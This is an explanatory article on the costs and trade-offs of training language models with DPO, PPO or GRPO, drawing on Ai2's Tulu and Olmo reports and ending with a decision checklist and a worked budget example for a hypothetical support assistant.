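Suppose every network has 8 billion parameters and the developer trains with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision, a common set-up. Each trained parameter then takes 16 bytes of memory: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight and the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only the two bytes for its weight. A trained network therefore takes 128 GB (8 billion × 16 bytes) and a frozen one 16 GB (8 billion × 2 bytes).

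| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 128 + 16 = 144 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 128 + 2 × 16 = 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference policy, reward model | 2 × 128 + 2 × 16 = 288 GB |

The reward model adds 16 GB. PPO's value network, which estimates how well an unfinished response will turn out, adds 128 GB. GRPO avoids the value network by comparing several responses to the same prompt, so it needs only 11% more memory than DPO. DPO can run with 128 GB if the developer computes the reference policy's log-probabilities for all pairs in advance.

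These totals leave out working memory, such as the intermediate results that training stores for each response. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the full amount for Llama-3-8B on eight A100 GPUs. PPO used 79.0 GB per GPU and GRPO used 64.4 GB, a difference of 14.6 GB. This is close to the difference calculated in the table, which is 128 GB in total, or 16 GB per GPU if the GPUs share it evenly. A training step took 70 seconds with PPO and 58 with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it took 23 seconds with PPO and 22 with GRPO. These times aren't enough to tell which method reaches a given quality sooner, because one may improve the model more per step.

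The developer also has to train the reward model first, which takes about three quarters as much computation as a DPO run on the same pairs. Training a reward model requires one forward and one backward pass per response. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about three forward passes. DPO also needs a forward pass through the reference policy, which brings its total to about four.

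### Sampling, tuning and engineering

In *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's technical report on an earlier family of open models, the final DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 80 GPU-hours cost $160. In a smaller experiment for the same project, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

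Much of the extra time goes into sampling. In training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. But a policy generates a response one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the policy's weights from memory at each step, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2's report on its newer models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that the GPUs used about 43% of their arithmetic capacity when pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model, but only about 1% when generating responses in a reinforcement-learning benchmark, even after the team had more than tripled the generation speed.

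For reinforcement learning with the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to write responses and eight to train, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. They estimate that writing responses took about five times as much computing as training for this model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate of five looks low, because eight machines busy a quarter of the time do the work of two, which gives a ratio of ten. The responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens because these models reason at length before they answer. The ratio should be much lower for a chat assistant that writes a few hundred tokens.

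Training costs rise quickly with model size and run length. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000. The two stages had different aims, so these figures compare only their cost.

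DPO needs tuning too. For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 tried six settings of a DPO variant that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. The average score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, while the starting model scored 55.7. A developer who tried only one setting could easily have concluded that the method made the model worse. For the next family of models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a search over five learning rates for DPO alone.

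Short runs make such searches practical. Ettinger and colleagues found reinforcement-learning experiments too slow and expensive to test every choice of data and algorithm, so they chose the data mixture using the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. Having to skip some experiments is therefore another drawback of reinforcement learning.

Evaluation during the recipe's development took another 10% to 20% of the computing budget. Scores from repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and 0.25 on a collection of math problems. A one-point gain on AlpacaEval in a single evaluation is therefore weak evidence for choosing one run over another.

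Engineering can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The final reinforcement-learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model originally took about 15 days. With better software for sampling and for passing new weights between machines, the team repeated it in six days with similar results. A small team that uses existing software gets some of this speedup without doing that engineering itself, but it still has to diagnose slow or unstable runs.

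### Audits and fresh labels

A reward model needs its own audit, with held-out pairs, controlled edits, a search for unlisted failures and an optimization test. Labelling usually costs more than computing in such an audit. If a specialist charges $5 per judgment, labelling 2,000 test pairs costs $10,000, more than 60 times the computing cost of the 8-billion-parameter DPO run.

The audit also goes out of date. As training changes the policy, its responses drift away from those the reward model learned from. Correcting for this means sampling responses from the current policy, having someone label them, retraining the reward model and testing it again. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, which trains a value model on preference data once and then freezes it. They warn that its fixed guidance may fail if conditions change a lot during training. As future work,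 they suggest periodically refreshing the model with new preference data.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how often to refresh the reward model. It puts the gain from dividing a run into $k$ rounds at $\beta d\ln k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. Going from one round to two takes one extra reward model, while going from four to eight takes four. If the formula holds, the first refresh or two give the most gain per extra reward model.

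Each refresh can also change the scale of the scores, so the developer has to readjust the KL penalty and any cut-offs based on the old scores. A developer who changes the policy's base model usually needs a new reward model as well.

Labels from a language model are much cheaper than labels from specialists, and the choice of model may not matter much. For *Tulu 3*, five language models labelled the same responses to 10,000 prompts, and DPO on each set of labels gave average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs per prompt. Recombining the responses to 64,000 prompts into 383,000 pairs gave about the same result as using one pair per prompt.

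DPO also needs upkeep, because its preference pairs, like a reward model's, become less typical of the policy's outputs as training changes the policy. But the developer can collect new pairs and train again without maintaining a second model.

### Uses beyond training

A developer can use a reward model for best-of-N after deploying the policy, but then pays for extra responses on every request. If each extra response costs $0.0001 to generate and score, best-of-16 adds $150 a month for 100,000 requests and $7,500 a month for five million. For a small service, best-of-N can be cheaper than another round of training.

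A DPO policy can use its implicit reward to select among its own responses, but it selected less well than an explicit reward model in the experiments by Swamy and colleagues. Scoring each response this way requires a pass through the reference policy, which takes about as much compute as scoring it with a reward model of the same size. Using the implicit reward therefore saves work during development but not once the system is in service.

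Filtering with a reward model can also save labelling costs, because it removes poor responses to a prompt before anyone pays to label them.

Reusing a reward model across policies spreads its fixed costs, but how widely a team can reuse it depends on what it is used for. In tests by Malik and colleagues, mismatched reward models did well at best-of-16 but poorly at PPO. A team with several policies could therefore share one reward model for best-of-N and filtering, but would probably need to train a separate one for each line of models it trains with reinforcement learning.

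### Examining the scorer before training a policy

A developer can reject a separate reward model before training a policy on it, which is impossible with DPO. This benefit is limited because a reward model that passes its audit can still produce a poor policy, so the developer has to test the policy in either case. With DPO, the developer can go straight to testing the policy's responses, which are what users will see.

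Catching a bad reward model early mostly avoids costs that arise only when a project uses a separate reward model. Suppose an audit costs $4,000 and a reinforcement-learning project costs $20,000. On cost alone, the audit is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of stopping a project that would have failed. With DPO, a training run may cost only $160 in computing, so it is often cheaper to train the policy and evaluate it than to run an audit first.

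The remaining benefit of a separate reward model is easier diagnosis. If a finished policy is overconfident, the cause could be the preference data, the training settings or the starting model. Controlled edits to responses can show whether the reward model already favored confident wording, and the developer can try a correction and rerun the tests within minutes. The same edits can test a DPO policy's implicit reward, but changing that reward requires retraining the policy. A separate reward model is therefore most valuable to a developer who expects several rounds of finding and fixing biases.

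### The options

The choice is wider than DPO or PPO, because the source of the labels and the training algorithm are separate decisions.

| Option | What the developer trains | Source of judgments on fresh responses | Main recurring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Policy | None | New pairs when the policy has to change |
| DPO on fresh pairs | Reward model, policy | Reward model | Sampling in rounds, refreshing the reward model |
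| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Reward model, policy and, with PPO, a value network | Reward model | Constant sampling, tuning, refreshing the reward model |
| A checker or prompted judge instead of a reward model | Policy | A program or a general language model | Judge calls, keeping the checks or instructions up to date |

The last option works with either DPO or reinforcement learning. The prompted judge can follow a rubric (a written list of criteria), which the developer can change in an afternoon without collecting labels. The judge still needs an audit, because it has its own biases that a policy can learn to exploit.

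Whether a separate reward model is worth its cost depends heavily on who labelled the original preference pairs. If a language model did, the developer can call it again on fresh responses, and a reward model trained on its labels is a cheaper, less accurate copy of it. If doctors or lawyers did, they can't rate every response in a training run, and a reward model may be the only affordable way to extend their judgments to new responses.

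### What developers of open models chose

Ai2 has used DPO in several generations of models and has published its reasoning. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reported that DPO worked at 70 billion parameters without PPO's engineering complexity. A year later, *Tulu 3* gave simplicity and speed as the reasons for using DPO to train on its preference data.

Quality was a weaker reason for that decision. In the experiment behind it, two PPO runs averaged 54.5 and 55.5, ordinary DPO averaged 55.2, and the best run of the length-normalized variant averaged 57.3. But the team tried six settings of that variant and only two of PPO, so the extra tuning may explain part of the gap. A reward model was also less necessary because most of the preference labels came from GPT-4o. Some pairs included a response from Tulu's own starting policy, and adding them improved the results, so the team got part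 of the benefit of fresh responses while using a fixed dataset.

Reinforcement learning was still used for tasks with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that training the 32-billion-parameter model no longer required a reward model after the switch from PPO to GRPO. A program already computed the rewards, so the reward model had probably been used only to initialize PPO's value network.

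For Olmo 3, Ai2 also made preference pairs without a judge. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. Ettinger and colleagues argue that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. These pairs would probably be poor training data for a reward model. It could learn to tell a large model's writing from a small one's without learning to rank the policy's own responses, which are much more similar to each other.

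The team then used an extended version of GRPO with five kinds of reward, none of which came from a trained reward model. Programs checked math answers, ran test cases on code and verified explicit instructions. For chat, a prompted Qwen3 32B model scored each response between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer for comparison. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 72.7 after DPO alone, 71.9 after reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 after both, so the two stages complemented each other.

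The long training run with the larger model shows a limit of this recipe. The model's score on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1, and its scores on safety, math and logic puzzles also rose. But its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 78.6 to 69.1, the same as before DPO, despite the judge's chat rewards. A developer whose main product is open-ended conversation might have stopped earlier or changed the mixture of rewards.

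Ai2's team also dropped the KL penalty and reports that this did not lead to overoptimization. Their result only weakly supports dropping it with a learned reward model, because much of their reward came from programs, which are harder to exploit.

All these reports come from one institute, Ai2, whose goals include reasoning and openness. According to Ettinger and colleagues, other open reasoning projects did less, with SmolLM3 using DPO but no reinforcement learning, and OpenThoughts3 and S1 using only supervised training. By contrast, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a company assistant whose developers settled on GRPO and a reward model. Ai2's choices are good evidence that a strong open model doesn't require a trained reward model, but they don't show that a reward model would have made Olmo 3 worse.

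### Questions to ask, in order

The cheapest questions come first, and a clear answer to any of them can end the process.

1. Can a program check the responses? To find out, the developer samples eight responses to each of 200 prompts, runs the checker and reads 50 of its verdicts. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all eight responses get the same reward. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, Ai2 therefore removed prompts that the policy already solved more than five times out of eight. If the verdicts are sound and many prompts get mixed results, a checker can replace the reward model on these tasks.

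2. Is DPO on the existing pairs good enough? The trial is a handful of runs with different learning rates, followed by a blind comparison with the starting model. The developer should set the target before seeing the results. If the policy meets it and passes the tests for length, confidence, agreement with mistaken users and refusals, there is no need to train anything else.

3. Can a prompted judge label fresh responses? The developer has the judge rank several hundred held-out pairs with trusted labels, in both orders, and compares its accuracy with that of a small reward model trained on the other pairs. Price depends on volume. Scoring eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts takes 160,000 judgments, which cost $1,600 at one cent each. Best-of-16 for a million requests a month takes 16 million judgments, or $160,000 a month. A judge that is affordable for training can therefore be far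 too expensive in service, where a trained reward model is the better choice.

4. Can the scorer find better responses than the policy usually writes? This is a best-of-N trial, with the DPO policy writing the responses and people comparing the selected ones with ordinary ones. It works for a judge as well as for a reward model. If the selected responses are no better, fresh labels from this scorer are unlikely to help, whichever algorithm uses them. The scorer may be inaccurate on these responses, or the policy's responses may be too much alike.

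5. Does reinforcement learning add anything to DPO on fresh pairs? The developer runs one round of each with the same scorer, prompts and number of sampled responses. Published results disagree on which is better, so the simpler method should win a tie. Reinforcement learning has a stronger case if the policy keeps improving throughout the trial and the project will run long enough to repay the engineering.

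The order of the questions matters because the DPO policy from the second question is also the baseline for the later ones. A developer who starts with reinforcement learning and compares it only with the original model may credit the reward model with gains that DPO would have produced for a few hundred dollars.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and runs an 8-billion-parameter support assistant that handles five million requests a month. Its specialists have labelled 21,000 preference pairs. The company has $30,000 to spend and wants a policy that beats the current assistant in 65% of blind comparisons. An engineer costs $5,000 a week, a specialist's judgment $5 and a GPU-hour $2.

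| Step | Engineering | Specialists | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and a blind test | $5,000 | 600 judgments, $3,000 | $50 | $8,050 |
| Reward model, audit and best-of-16 trial | $5,000 | 800 judgments, $4,000 | $50 | $9,050 |
| A round of DPO on fresh pairs | $5,000 | 1,400 judgments, $7,000 | $100 | $12,100 |
| GRPO instead of that round | $15,000 | 1,400 judgments, $7,000 | $2,700 | $24,700 |

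The computing figure for DPO scales the *Tulu 3* run down from 271,000 pairs to the 20,000 left after the company sets aside 1,000 for testing. This gives about six GPU-hours for each of four learning rates. The GRPO figure covers three runs of 448 GPU-hours each, the length of the PPO run in *Tulu 3*. The last two rows include 800 labels on fresh responses for rechecking and refreshing the reward model.

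No program can check the assistant's answers, so the company starts with DPO. The new policy wins 348 of 600 comparisons with the current assistant (58%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 62%), which is an improvement but short of the target.

A prompted judge agrees with the specialists on 64% of the 1,000 held-out pairs, and a reward model trained on the other pairs agrees on 71%. The margin of error is about three points for each. The judge apparently lacks some of the specialists' knowledge of the software, so the company continues with the reward model.

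The reward model also passes its edit tests. Padding a correct answer lowers the model's accuracy by four points, and hedging lowers it by six. Both drops are within the ten-point limit the company set in advance. Specialists read 200 of the edited answers and confirm that the edits did not change the answers' meaning.

Next, the DPO policy generates 16 responses to each of 600 new prompts. Specialists compare the response the reward model scores highest with an ordinary response from the same policy. The company has decided to continue only if the whole 95% interval for the win rate lies above 55%, because a smaller gain would not justify the cost.

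The favorites win 312 comparisons, or 52%, with an interval of 48% to 56%. The company stops there and releases the DPO policy. The 71% accuracy on held-out pairs did not carry over to the policy's 16 responses, because those responses are much more alike, while the held-out pairs often set a good answer against a clearly worse one. A small gain is possible, but the company would be spending most of its remaining $12,900 on a gain it has not seen. The full $12,900 would pay for 2,580 specialist labels on the new policy's own responses, which DPO could use directly.

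If the reward model's favorites had won 360 comparisons in the best-of-16 trial instead of 312, with everything else the same, the decision would change. Their win rate would be 60%, with an interval of 56% to 64%. Specialists would clearly prefer the favorites to the policy's usual responses, so the reward model's labels would be worth training on. GRPO would still exceed the budget, but a round of DPO on fresh pairs would fit with $800 to spare. Using best-of-16 in service would deliver the gain immediately, but at $7,500 a month it would cost more than the DPO round within two months. The company would therefore pay for the DPO round, and release the new policy only if it beat the first DPO policy in another blind test.
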